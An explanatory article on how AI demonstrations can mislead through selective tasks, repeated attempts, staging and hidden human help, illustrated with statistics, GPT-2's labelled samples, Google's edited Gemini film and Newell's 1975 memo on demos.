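# How technology demonstrations shape judgement of AI progress

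## What a demonstration can and cannot show

A technology demonstration, or demo, is an event arranged to show an audience what a system can do by running it. The sociologist Claude Rosental similarly defines it as a presentation of a technology in action, in a chapter for Eckel, Ernst and Schröter's *TECH* (2023), a collection of essays on the subject. His examples range from Apple product launches to market traders selling household appliances. The practice is older than computers. In the eighteenth century, lecturers used the Atwood machine, a pulley with two weights, to show people the laws of motion at work.

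A demonstration of artificial intelligence (AI) may be a developer typing questions into a chatbot on stage, or a recording of an agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) filling in forms on a website. It may also be a private session for one guest or a committee of lawmakers. Viewers form beliefs about how good the system is and how fast the field is moving, and some go on to invest or legislate. Their estimates can be too high or too low. A good demonstration can make a weak system look strong, but it can also correct someone who had dismissed the technology and would not have been persuaded by test scores.

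### Demonstrations and evaluations

An evaluation is the other way to find out what a system can do. The evaluator fixes the tasks, conditions and scoring in advance, then reports every result. An evaluation differs from a demonstration in who picks the tasks, who counts the attempts, who scores them and who sees the failures.

In a demo, the presenter usually picks the tasks, often after weeks of learning which ones go well. Evaluators choose tasks before they know how the system will do on them, and try to make them represent some larger body of work. The presenter may also have run the same request a dozen times beforehand. The audience can't tell, and because language models often give different answers to the same request, one success doesn't show how reliably the system can do the task. Evaluators specify the number of tries in their rules.

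A demo audience judges a system informally, by watching it and listening to the presenter, usually without an answer key or time to check the results. An evaluator, by contrast, needs a scoring rule that someone else could apply and get the same number. A demo audience also sees only the failures that happen live, not those the developer saw in rehearsal, whereas a reader who sees a published evaluation score of 62 per cent knows that 38 per cent of the attempts failed.

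Many real cases fall between a demonstration and a test. If a guest brings her own questions in a sealed envelope, the developer no longer chooses the tasks but may still decide how many tries the system gets, and the guest may still judge the answers by eye. A company that runs its model on a fixed test several times and publishes only the best run makes the result somewhat more like a demonstration, whatever it calls it. It is therefore safer to check who chose the tasks, set the number of tries, judged the answers and selected the results than to rely on the label.

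A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a task, so two teams with different harnesses can get different scores from the same model. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which allows the model to score well by recall. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

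Contamination and elicitation affect demonstrations too. A presenter may choose a famous puzzle with solutions all over the internet, which makes contamination as much of a concern as it is in a benchmark. But elicitation can make a demonstration a better guide to what a system can do at its best than an outsider's test with default settings, because developers know their own system best and have usually built a good harness for it. An impressive demonstration and a poor independent score can therefore both be accurate accounts of the same model.

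### One success and a success rate

The claim "this system cannot do X" means that no attempt at X will ever succeed, so one genuine success refutes it, even if later attempts fail. Such a success is an existence proof, which shows that the system can do X but not how often. The success rate is the share of attempts on a defined set of tasks that succeed. Calculating it requires the total number of attempts, which a demonstration rarely includes.

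Suppose a start-up builds an agent that reconciles accounts, which means matching a company's bank statement against its own books and explaining each difference. The founders test it on 200 months of books from small businesses, and it gets 30 of them right, or 15 per cent. They then invite an accountant who has said for years that no program would ever do this work, and they run the agent on one of those 30 months, one that it gets right every time. It works, and the accountant has to admit that she was wrong.

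She cannot tell whether she has just watched this agent or a rival's agent that gets 180 of the 200 right, because the rival's founders could put on exactly the same ten minutes. She might hand the work over to an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time and check the results, but with one that is right 15 per cent of the time she would spend her days repairing its work.

If the accountant draws the month at random and the agent succeeds, she learns something about its success rate, since the 90 per cent agent was six times as likely to succeed as the 15 per cent one. But one success is limited evidence, because an agent with a true rate of 5 per cent would still pass a single fair trial one time in twenty. The usual statistical standard rules out only rates that would produce a result this good less than 5 per cent of the time, so she can rule out only rates below 5 per cent. Ten successes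 in ten fair draws would let her rule out rates below roughly 74 per cent. If the founders choose the month, she cannot make this calculation unless she knows how they chose, and she then needs the formulas for selection.

She has also learned little about what else the agent can do. If a human bookkeeper reconciled the same month in front of her, she could reasonably assume that he could also handle a scanned receipt or a missing invoice, because people tend to learn these skills together. She would have to test the agent on each one.

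A demonstration is genuine only if the agent did the work itself, without a person quietly steering it, and got the right answer, which an audience often cannot check on the spot. If the month's books and their reconciliation were in the training data, the agent has shown that it can recall the answer, which is a much smaller achievement than working it out.

A failed demonstration is weaker evidence about what a model can do than a successful one. An agent that fails on stage may have a bad harness or clumsy instructions, and a better-prepared team could get the same model through the same task next week. A long run of failures is good evidence that the success rate under those conditions is low, but it does not prove that the task is impossible. Sceptics who rest their case on a failed demo can therefore be proved wrong by later results.

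How much an existence proof shows therefore depends on the question. If a bank wants to know whether a program can break into its network, one real success is most of the evidence it needs, since an attacker can try again and failed attempts may have few consequences for him. A mathematical proof that survives checking is valid, however many bad drafts came before it. For payroll or driving a car, the success rate is nearly all that matters. The deciding factors seem to be how serious a failure is and how easily somebody can recognise a success. Even the 15 per cent agent would be useful to the accountant if she could quickly and reliably spot the good reconciliations.

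### Who watches, and why

Developers show their systems to prominent individuals, to officials and to the public, and they want something different from each.

A prominent observer is someone, such as a famous investor or scientist, whose reported impression influences what other people believe, how they spend money or what policies they make. Developers may want this person's money or advice. They also gain from what the person says afterwards, because it reaches people who will never see the session. Those people hear the observer's conclusion, usually without learning which tasks were tried or which ones failed.

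Few of the officials who write rules and spend public money have the time or staff to run their own tests. A company may show them a product, hoping for a contract or a lenient law. Researchers who worry about the technology may show them a similar system doing something dangerous, hoping for a stricter law. Both groups choose their examples for a purpose, so an official has reason to ask them the same questions.

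The public matters to developers as customers, recruits and small investors. As Eckel and colleagues point out, people know demos and the technologies in them mainly through media, such as recordings and news reports. When a developer also releases the system, people can try it on their own tasks and record the failures they find, which they can't do with a video.

Audiences also have their own uses for a demo. Rosental observed a one-day investment summit in Jerusalem in 2020 that had more than 23,000 registered participants. Entrepreneurs used demos to look for investors, partners and clients, and investors used them to decide whom to back. Politicians could associate themselves with technological progress, and journalists got attractive pictures and an event to report. Several of these groups benefit from an impressive demo whether or not the product later works as promised. This is a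 reason for caution about the enthusiasm such events produce, though it does not make any particular claim false.

Presenters also tailor demonstrations to their audience. *Demo or Die*, a field study of an information-systems research laboratory, describes how innovators built their image of the audience into both the story they told and the device itself. Demos played a crucial role in the organisation, although they did not count in the researchers' formal assessment. If AI developers also tailor their demos, an investor and a senator shown "the same" system may have seen rather different things.

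### A performance before witnesses

In 2009 Wally Smith, who studied demonstrations of information technology, called this kind of event the "theatre of use". Perriam (2018), in a thesis on digital demonstrations, compares the phrase with an older one, the "theatre of proof", which the sociologist Bruno Latour used for Louis Pasteur's public trials, including that of his anthrax vaccine. Pasteur wanted spectators to accept a scientific proposition, whereas someone demonstrating business software acts out its use so that spectators will picture the product in their own working day.

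Smith took his concepts from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who analysed ordinary social behaviour as if it were acting. Goffman used "frame" for people's shared sense of what kind of event they are taking part in. He used "keying" for redoing a serious activity as something everyone understands differently, as when a fight becomes a play-fight or a wedding becomes a rehearsal. On this view, a demo is a keyed version of work. When the start-up's founders perform for the accountant, the agent really runs, but the deadline and the client company may be made up, which is no more a lie than acting is.

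The accountant cannot tell how much of the demonstration is staged. She knows that the deadline is fake, but she may not know whether somebody tidied the bank statement beforehand, or whether the founders would have stepped in if the agent had stalled. She needs to know both before she buys the product.

People asked how watching something can lead to knowledge of it long before software existed. In the 1660s the natural philosopher Robert Boyle was experimenting with an air-pump, a machine that drew the air out of a glass globe. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes his view that an experience needed many witnesses to count as a matter of fact. The Royal Society also used the pump as a showpiece, and entertained the Danish ambassador with it in 1661. When the Society was preparing to receive the King, Christopher Wren advised against experiments that were too dry and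 against mere conjuring. He wanted something surprising "whose use and advantage is obvious without a lecture", advice that would still suit anyone planning a demo.

Boyle and his colleagues knew that a roomful of impressed visitors was weak support, so they sought stronger evidence. Shapin (1984) recounts in *Pump and Circumstance* that Robert Hooke, Boyle's collaborator, drew up a procedure for witnesses to sign a register of what they had seen. Boyle named his best witnesses and gave their qualifications. Their credibility followed social rank, so an Oxford professor counted for more than an Oxfordshire peasant. This was sensible when the professor understood the apparatus, but it also let social standing partly substitute for evidence. Boyle published his methods so that others could repeat the experiments, but he was disappointed to have heard of only one or two other working pumps after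 five or six years.

Most readers had to take Boyle's word, so he wrote long, detailed reports to help them picture the scene as if they had been there, a technique Shapin calls "virtual witnessing". Boyle included the experiments that failed and admitted that his pumps leaked, partly to assure readers that he was not holding back inconvenient results. Shapin cautions that no report can list every circumstance that might have affected an experiment, so even Boyle's account of what went wrong was a selection.

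## How choosing tasks and attempts inflates results

To avoid a failure in front of the accountant, the start-up's founders can record their agent repeatedly and send her only a recording in which it succeeds. Their chance of getting one depends on the agent's success rate and on how many recordings they are willing to make.

### The chance of a success to show

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one has no effect on the others, the chance that k of them all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one succeeds:

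chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row. If the founders record ten attempts, they therefore have a 65 per cent chance of getting a success they can show, and with 29 attempts the chance rises to 95 per cent. Even if the agent succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, they have a 63 per cent chance of recording at least one success in a hundred attempts.

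Real attempts are rarely fully independent. A presenter who learns from each failure and rewrites the instructions may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. The value of p can also differ greatly between tasks. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, p for that question is close to zero and rerunning it won't help, however well the model does on average.

### What an observer should conclude

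Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be strong, with a success rate of 90 per cent, or weak, with a rate of 20 per cent. She then watches one attempt, which nobody selected, and it succeeds. If 100 strong systems and 100 weak ones each made one attempt, the strong systems would produce 90 successes on average and the weak ones 20. Strong systems account for 90 of those 110 successes, so she should now be about 82 per cent confident that this system is strong.

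If each developer instead makes ten attempts in private and shows a success if there is one, all 100 strong systems will almost certainly produce one, since a strong system fails ten times in a row only once in ten billion. About 89 of the weak systems will too, because 1 − 0.8^10 is 0.89. Of the 189 systems that could have produced the success an observer sees, 100 are strong, so her confidence that the system is strong should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent, even though the recording may be identical to one of a success on a single attempt.

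Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the system is strong than if it is weak. That ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, for the unselected success and about 1.12 for the best of ten. For the best of thirty it is almost exactly 1, so the recording barely helps to tell the two systems apart.

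The observer often doesn't know how many attempts were made. If she thinks she is equally likely to be watching a single attempt or the best of ten, she should end up at 63 per cent. Observers who ignore the number of attempts, a mistake psychologists call selection neglect, will stay at 82 per cent.

Presenters can prevent the mistake by stating the number of attempts, which may reverse the conclusion. If the developer says that he stopped at his first success and that it came on the third try, the probability of that sequence is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent, for a strong system and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 per cent, for a weak one. The observer should then be only 7 per cent confident that the system is strong, even though she has watched it succeed.

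### The labels on GPT-2's samples

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user types. The announcement post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), labelled each sample of the model's writing with the number of tries it took, an early disclosure of this kind. Readers could not rerun the examples because OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse.

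OpenAI labelled three of its eight published continuations "first try" and one "second try". An essay on the American Civil War took 5 tries, and a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes took 10. An acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. That makes 70 tries for eight samples, or about one in nine. According to the same post, about 50 per cent of samples were reasonable when the topic was common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. Some of the published prompts were much stranger, and a sample probably had to be better than reasonable to be published. The unicorn story still contained a mistake, describing the unicorns as having four horns.

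The labels don't make clear what counted as a "try". If the researchers stopped at the first good unicorn story, the success rate on that prompt was probably near one in ten. If they generated ten stories and picked their favourite, the other nine may have been nearly as good. The researchers also judged the samples by eye, so the count depends on their taste.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the post that it had chosen the samples by hand and was therefore "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", although it believed they were "not too unrepresentative". The labels give the number of attempts at each published prompt, but readers can't tell how many other prompts the researchers tried and dropped.

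### Choosing the tasks

The prompts that OpenAI dropped are an example of task selection, which can inflate a result even when the presenter makes only one attempt at each task. The accountant's case shows how task selection combines with repeated attempts. Suppose 20 of the 200 months are easy, and the agent gets those right 60 per cent of the time but the other 180 only 10 per cent of the time. It can then expect 12 successes on the easy months and 18 on the rest, or 30 in 200, the same 15 per cent as before.

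If the founders pick an easy month, a single attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, four times the overall rate. If they also allow themselves three attempts at it, the chance of at least one success rises to 94 per cent, about 1.6 times the chance with one attempt. Together, these choices make a success more than six times as likely as it would be in one attempt at a random month.

They can do this without knowing in advance which tasks are easy. If the success rate is 1 per cent on every month, ten attempts at one month produce at least one success about 10 per cent of the time, while ten attempts at each of ten months, a hundred in all, do so 63 per cent of the time. If some tasks are easier than others, spreading the same number of attempts across more tasks also helps. The 15 per cent agent has a 69 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts at the same random month,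 but an 80 per cent chance if it tries ten random months once each, since one of them may be easy.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a public collection of datasets for testing programs that classify measurements taken over time, includes a deliberately absurd example. It changes a standard method by deleting the first quarter of every series. The changed method does worse than the original on the collection as a whole, but better on each of twenty datasets picked for the purpose. The paper adds that an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether researchers chose a subset fairly, before they had any results, or picked it afterwards.

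In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much a researcher can improve a method's ranking by choosing which datasets to report. They ran thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen datasets, then ranked the methods on different subsets of the datasets. When four datasets were selected to favour a given method, about as many as most studies in the field use, 46 per cent of the methods could be ranked first and 77 per cent could be ranked in the top three. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from thirteen, which gives a researcher many chances to find a favourable selection. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40 per cent.

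Results can be inflated without anyone cheating. Roque and colleagues count even a small, accidental selection as cherry-picking, and a researcher who uses four convenient datasets may get a good result by luck. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) calls this problem a "benchmark lottery", in which small changes to the set of tasks produce a different winner.

Task selection can also make a system look worse than it is. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting faces in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best of six AI models, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, or 10.6 per cent, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and coding, solved 3.5 per cent. A presenter could build a demo from the nine puzzles GPT-5.5 solved, and a sceptic could build one from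 the other 76. Both demos would show genuine results, but an audience could not infer much from either about how the model handles a legal contract.

### What a clean live run is worth

In a live demonstration, the presenter can't choose which attempts to show if they fix the number beforehand and everyone sees them all. The accountant can also keep the presenter from choosing the tasks by drawing the months at random. If the agent then gets ten out of ten months right, she might feel justified in trusting it.

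Her ten straight successes are weaker evidence than they look, because they still allow a success rate as low as the 74 per cent mentioned earlier. Solving (1 − f)^10 = 0.05 gives a failure rate, f, of about 0.26, at which ten straight successes would happen 5 per cent of the time. For longer runs without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 straight successes the failure rate could still be about 3 per cent, and she would need about 300 to lower the bound to 1 per cent.

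Ten successes in ten live trials are still excellent evidence that a system is not a poor one, but they barely help to distinguish a good system from an excellent one. A system with a 90 per cent success rate passes all ten trials 35 per cent of the time, while one with a 20 per cent rate does so about once in ten million runs, so the observer in the earlier example can dismiss the weak system. But a 99 per cent system passes all ten 90 per cent of the time, so it is only about 2.6 times as likely as the 90 per cent system to produce what she saw.

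If the demonstration is recorded, the founders can choose which run to show. An agent with an 80 per cent success rate on each task completes ten tasks without error about 11 per cent of the time. If the founders film ten such runs, they have a 68 per cent chance of getting at least one without an error.

### Pass@k, a score for the best of several attempts

Researchers also deliberately report the best of several attempts, using a score called pass@k. It is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set out the usual way to calculate it. The paper tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer programs, on 164 handwritten problems, marked automatically by running tests on each answer.

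The obvious method is to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, n, at each problem (they used 200) and counted the correct ones, c. Their estimator is

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If one attempt in ten was correct and k is 5, for instance, exactly half of the possible groups of five leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate for that problem is 50 per cent.

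Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the earlier formula gives too low an answer on average. Here, the observed rate of 10 per cent gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. This calculation treats the five attempts as draws from the same ten with each one put back afterwards, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues' own estimator is unbiased, which means its average over many repetitions equals the true value, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

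The method requires n independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases in a single submission as n. A program that passes 180 of its 200 tests counts as one attempt.

Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt, 46.8 per cent with ten and 72.3 per cent with a hundred. If its chance of success had been 28.8 per cent on every problem, ten attempts would have solved 97 per cent of them. The actual figure was much lower because the problems differed so much in difficulty. For three example problems in the paper, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts would almost always solve the easiest, but would solve the hardest only 5 per cent of the time. Calculating a system's best-of-ten score therefore requires its success rate on each task, not just its average.

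### When the best of k is a fair measure

As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k assumes that an "oracle" who already knows the tests picks the best attempt. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one attempt. When the researchers generated a hundred attempts and submitted the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5 per cent. When they used the tests to choose, it was 77.5 per cent. A user without the tests would therefore have missed most of the gain.

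Users sometimes have tests they can use to choose among attempts. Chen and colleagues also tried Codex on competition problems that each come with three worked examples, which anyone can use as a rough check. On the introductory problems, a single attempt succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of a thousand attempts succeeded on 25.0 per cent of problems. When they discarded every attempt that failed the three examples and took one of those left, the success rate was 22.8 per cent. In this case, it would have been fair to tell users to expect close to the best-of-a-thousand score, if they could generate a thousand attempts per problem.

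Testing a system with only one attempt per problem may also make it look less capable than it is. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, argues for pass@k, which measures whether any of k attempts succeeds, because a model may fail a hard problem in a few tries but solve it when given more. The result with more tries is the relevant one for an attacker, or for a mathematician with a program that verifies proofs. A count of solved mathematics problems still doesn't give a success rate unless the developer also says how many problems the system attempted.

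The measure is misleading when nobody can easily check the answers, and an imperfect check becomes less useful as correct answers become rarer. If a reviewer accepts every correct reconciliation and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, and the agent is right 15 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of what she accepts will be correct. If the agent is right only 1 per cent of the time, that share falls to 17 per cent, and more attempts will mostly give her more wrong answers to accept.

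Very large values of k, the number of attempts per task, can make scores misleading even with a perfect answer key. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, on the grounds that more would give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer by luck. This risk is particularly high for problems whose answer is a single number. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows without limit, the score approaches the share of tasks with any chance of success, however small.

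The choice between pass@1 and pass@k can also determine whether a new model looks like progress. Developers often finish building a model with reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, it usually raises pass@1 but may lower pass@k, because the model settles on its most promising approach and stops trying less likely ones that occasionally work. The guide recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and says developers should never switch between them without disclosing it. Chen and colleagues found that the best settings for one attempt differed from the best settings for a hundred, so even openly labelled pass@1 and pass@k scores may come from the same model run in two different ways.

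*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work for AI agents, shows how much these measures can differ. It tested a Google Gemini model and an Anthropic Claude Opus model eight times on each of 25 tasks.

| Measure | Gemini | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one success in eight attempts | 76% | 68% |
| Success rate of a single attempt (derived) | 37.5–40% | 41.5–42.5% |
| Tasks with eight successes in eight attempts | 0% | 24% |

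The figures for a single attempt are inferred from other results in the paper. It also reports the share of pairs of attempts, and of groups of four, in which every attempt succeeded, and only a few patterns of results fit those numbers.

Gemini leads by two tasks on the best of eight, and Opus leads on both of the other measures. Gemini's lead could easily be luck, especially as pass@k is very noisy when k is close to the total number of attempts, a weakness that *Don't Pass@k* (2025) discusses. Opus's six-task lead in the bottom row is harder to attribute to chance. A presenter could show genuine Gemini successes on 19 different banking tasks, even though Gemini completed none of them on every attempt.

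A best-of-many figure can also pool attempts by different systems. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive software security, gives pass@1 and pass@4 for each of eleven agents. It also reports that at least one agent solved 230 of the 250 tasks, or 92 per cent. That figure takes the best of 44 attempts per task, four by each agent, so a company that buys one agent and runs it once should expect a much lower success rate.

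## How staging changes what an audience sees

Rehearsal, editing and a flattering description can make a successful demonstration look more impressive. AI researchers were discussing this in 1975, when Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, wrote *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, a memo on how to give demos to laboratory visitors. He used "demo" to mean any interaction between a visitor, an experimental system and a scientist who explains it.

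He listed five functions of a demo. It can support a claim that the system has some ability, explain how the system works, entertain visitors during a long day of briefings, or teach them the basics of the field. It can also "strut", his word for showing the quality and style of the researchers' work. He thought strutting was rarely the main purpose, but it was almost always in the background and was a major part of what visitors took away. Some executives might get nearly all their basic education in a science from demos and official presentations. A visitor can therefore leave with a firm opinion of a whole laboratory, or a whole field, after seeing one narrow ability.

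Newell advised researchers to freeze a version of the system, test it from a cold start, and avoid last-minute improvements unless they test everything again. They should make each point within a few minutes and keep something happening on the screen. He also recommended presenting background material about the system, because this material is almost sure to work and can rescue a demo when the main part fails. Visitors also resist it less than they would a claim, because an explanation doesn't prompt them to look for a counter-argument.

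Newell also advised that a demo should not look like a demo. A canned set-piece makes visitors feel that nobody prepared it for them, and it "probably conceals as much as it reveals" about current research. Yet he admitted that much of what makes a demo reliable also makes it look canned. To counter this, presenters could act as if they might do something different at any moment, or let the visitor operate the system. They could include very recent results and have optional extras ready, so that the demo seems much larger than the path it follows. They should also look casual, since visitors who see telephone calls and a countdown will think that getting the system to run is a big deal.

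Letting the visitor take over produces real evidence. If the accountant changes an amount in the bank statement and the agent still reconciles the books, she has seen it handle something the founders didn't rehearse. The other techniques mostly change her impression of the agent. A relaxed presenter may lead her to overestimate how often it works, and extras she never asks to see may lead her to overestimate how much it can do. Newell seems to have assumed that the system was as flexible as the demo made it look, but the visitor can't know whether it is.

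Newell also worried that visitors would underrate good work. Most don't know the field well enough to tell whether they should be impressed, so he wanted presenters to show what other systems could do. A visitor who returned to a large project after a year might also see no progress, especially if the researchers were still using an old demo. He suggested showing the earlier state of the system alongside the current one. An AI developer could do the same by giving the same request to last year's model and this year's.

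### Three kinds of fake

Newell's rule was that demos should "(almost) never be fake", and he distinguished three kinds of fake. In a pure fake, the system appears to be running, but the audience is watching stored or edited output from an earlier run. A recapitulation fake runs live but shows nothing that the presenter couldn't have printed out beforehand. In a support fake, the presenters fake some of the system's surroundings so that the part of the system they want to show can run.

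The start-up's original demo was close to a recapitulation fake. The founders ran their agent on a month that it gets right every time, so the accountant would have learned nearly as much from a printout of yesterday's run. Passengers learn similarly little when engineers demonstrate a self-driving car on a single rehearsed route. The car may steer itself the whole way, but the ride doesn't show how it would handle other streets.

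The founders' made-up client company is a support fake, part of what Smith called the theatre of use. It does no harm unless it makes the agent's task easier. For instance, if every payment on the invented bank statement carries the correct invoice number, the agent no longer has to do the hardest part of the matching.

Newell thought that researchers had legitimate reasons to fake things in demonstrations. He wrote that most films of computers at work showed what looked like a single performance but had never happened in one run. His group's 20-minute film about HEARSAY-I, a program for recognising speech, was an exception, because every performance that looked continuous came from a single run. He called this a "hidden" feature, and viewers had no way of telling the film from an edited one. He proposed that the demo itself should clearly announce all fakery. An announcement within the demo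 reaches everyone who watches it, including people who see a copy years later.

### Google's Gemini film

In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a model that accepts images as well as text, with a film called *Hands-on with Gemini*. A person draws, plays games and does tricks on a table while a voice comments and answers questions, apparently in real time. The voice identifies a duck in a half-finished drawing and keeps track of a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that the film had 1.6 million views on YouTube.

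Google staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, rather than the video and spoken questions. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg was the first journalist to report this, and Google confirmed it. Much of the information was already public. *How it's Made* (Alexander Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, had included many of the actual prompts on the day of the release. TechCrunch, a technology news site, and the BBC both compared these prompts with the video.

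| Scene | What the film appeared to show | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Gemini names the game after watching silent gestures | Three stills together, with a question and a hint that it was a game |
| Planets | Gemini puts three drawings in order when asked if the order is correct | A still, with a question that also told it to consider distance from the sun |
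| Cups | Gemini follows the hidden ball by eye | The ball's starting position, two worked examples of a swap, and stills of the next swap |
| Toy duck | Gemini works out the material after the person squeezes the duck | A still, then a typed statement that the duck squeaks |
| World map | Gemini invents a guessing game | The rules of the game, with a wrong guess and a right one as examples |

Chen's post also contained results that made Gemini look less perceptive. When it received the three hand pictures one at a time, it described an open right hand, a person knocking on a wooden door, and two fingers standing for the number two. It named the game only when it had all three pictures and the hint. This shows that Gemini could identify the game with that help, but viewers thought they had seen it do a good deal more, picking out the meaningful gestures from a moving scene without being told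 what to look for. Chen also wrote that Gemini didn't always follow the cups and that swapping two empty ones sometimes seemed to cause errors, but the film showed only a successful attempt.

Google disclosed some of the editing. According to *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, an article by the American law firm Kelley Drye, the film opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The description below it said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and linked to Chen's post, but viewers had to click "more" to see either. Neither statement mentioned still images or typed prompts. TechCrunch's reporter took the notice about delays to mean that Google had cut an occasional hesitation or long answer. He wrote that the film had weakened his doubts that Google could produce a serious competitor. A partial disclosure can mislead because a viewer who reads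 about two edits may reasonably assume that there were no others.

A Google spokesperson said that the film showed real prompts and outputs, and asked TechCrunch to remove the word "faked" from its headline. A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Google's chatbot, told a conference that the film was "completely real" and that Google had shortened parts of it for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, made the more modest claim that the film illustrated what products built with Gemini "could" look like.

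Hsiao's description was accurate for the model's answers, and nobody seems to have shown that Google invented any of them. It is harder to defend as a description of the interaction, which was most of what viewers admired. The claim about the prompts also needs qualifying, because the film could have shown a real question and still left out part of what the model had received. In a version of the planets exchange that Vinyals published, the question contained no hint about the sun, but earlier instructions had told Gemini that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects.

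Gemini's real abilities at the time were good but not exceptional. The Decoder's *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach to demonstrating Gemini's multimodal capabilities* (2023) concluded that both versions of the model, Pro and Ultra, had the underlying abilities such an assistant would need, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already shown them. The BBC also judged Google's and OpenAI's models to be very similar. TechCrunch noted that Google hadn't told viewers which version they were watching. Pro was already available, but Ultra wasn't due until the following year.

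The National Advertising Division, an American industry body that checks advertisements, later opened an inquiry into whether the film accurately showed Gemini's speed and its responses to voice and video. *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (BBB National Programs, September 2024) reports that Google agreed to remove the film from search results and keep it viewable only with the post explaining how it was made. The Division did not rule on whether the film was misleading.

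Google has since released products that do much of what the film pretended to show. In 2025, Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* announced that anyone with an Android phone or an iPhone could show Gemini something through the camera and talk about it for free. Business Today's *Google announces Gemini 4 Live* describes a newer model that can watch a live camera feed and speak up when something changes. Google says this model begins to answer aloud in 0.39 seconds, compared with 1.44 seconds for its predecessor. These response times don't show how often the model would find the ball.

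The film was a poor description of Gemini in 2023 but a fairly good forecast of where the product was going. People who believed it overestimated what Google had, but anyone who learned it was staged and concluded that such conversations were far off underestimated how soon they would be possible.

### Help that the audience doesn't see

Some of the hints in Google's prompts gave the model part of the answer. Users write instructions too, so a hint is fair if someone who didn't know the answer could have supplied it. A user can ask for three planets in order of distance from the sun without knowing the order. But if she asks what someone's hands are doing, the hint "it's a game" is already part of the answer. The worked examples for the cups fall in between, because a user could write them, but watching the ball herself would probably be quicker.

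People can also do part of the task while the system runs. In a respectable version of this, which Newell called incremental simulation, people perform the parts of a job that the program can't yet do, so that the whole process works from the beginning, and researchers gradually reduce the human role. Newell asked when anyone could call such a system operational, and left the question open.

A little hidden help can make a large difference on a long task. Suppose the founders' agent needs 20 steps to reconcile a month, gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and fails if it makes a single mistake. If mistakes are independent, it finishes without one 36 per cent of the time, because 0.95^20 is 0.36. Now suppose an employee watches from another room and quietly corrects up to one mistake in each run. The run then succeeds if the agent makes no mistakes or exactly one:

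0.95^20 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 = 0.36 + 0.38 = 0.74

If the employee can correct up to two mistakes, the success rate reaches 92 per cent. He does at most a tenth of the steps, but the accountant sees an agent that looks good enough to buy. Choosing the months at random won't protect her, because he can correct mistakes in any month. She has to ask how many times a person stepped in, and who will correct the mistakes after she buys the agent.

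Founders don't need to hide an employee who checks their program's work, because a service that combines the two may be well worth buying as long as the price covers the employee's time. Similarly, a demonstration of a remotely controlled robot can honestly show the machine's balance and grip strength, but it is not evidence that the robot can decide what to pick up.

### Wishful mnemonics

Presenters also influence what people see by how they describe it. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Mitchell's essay on overconfidence in the field, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), recalls the report and how little the machine could do. By 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that perceptrons could solve only very limited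 kinds of problem.

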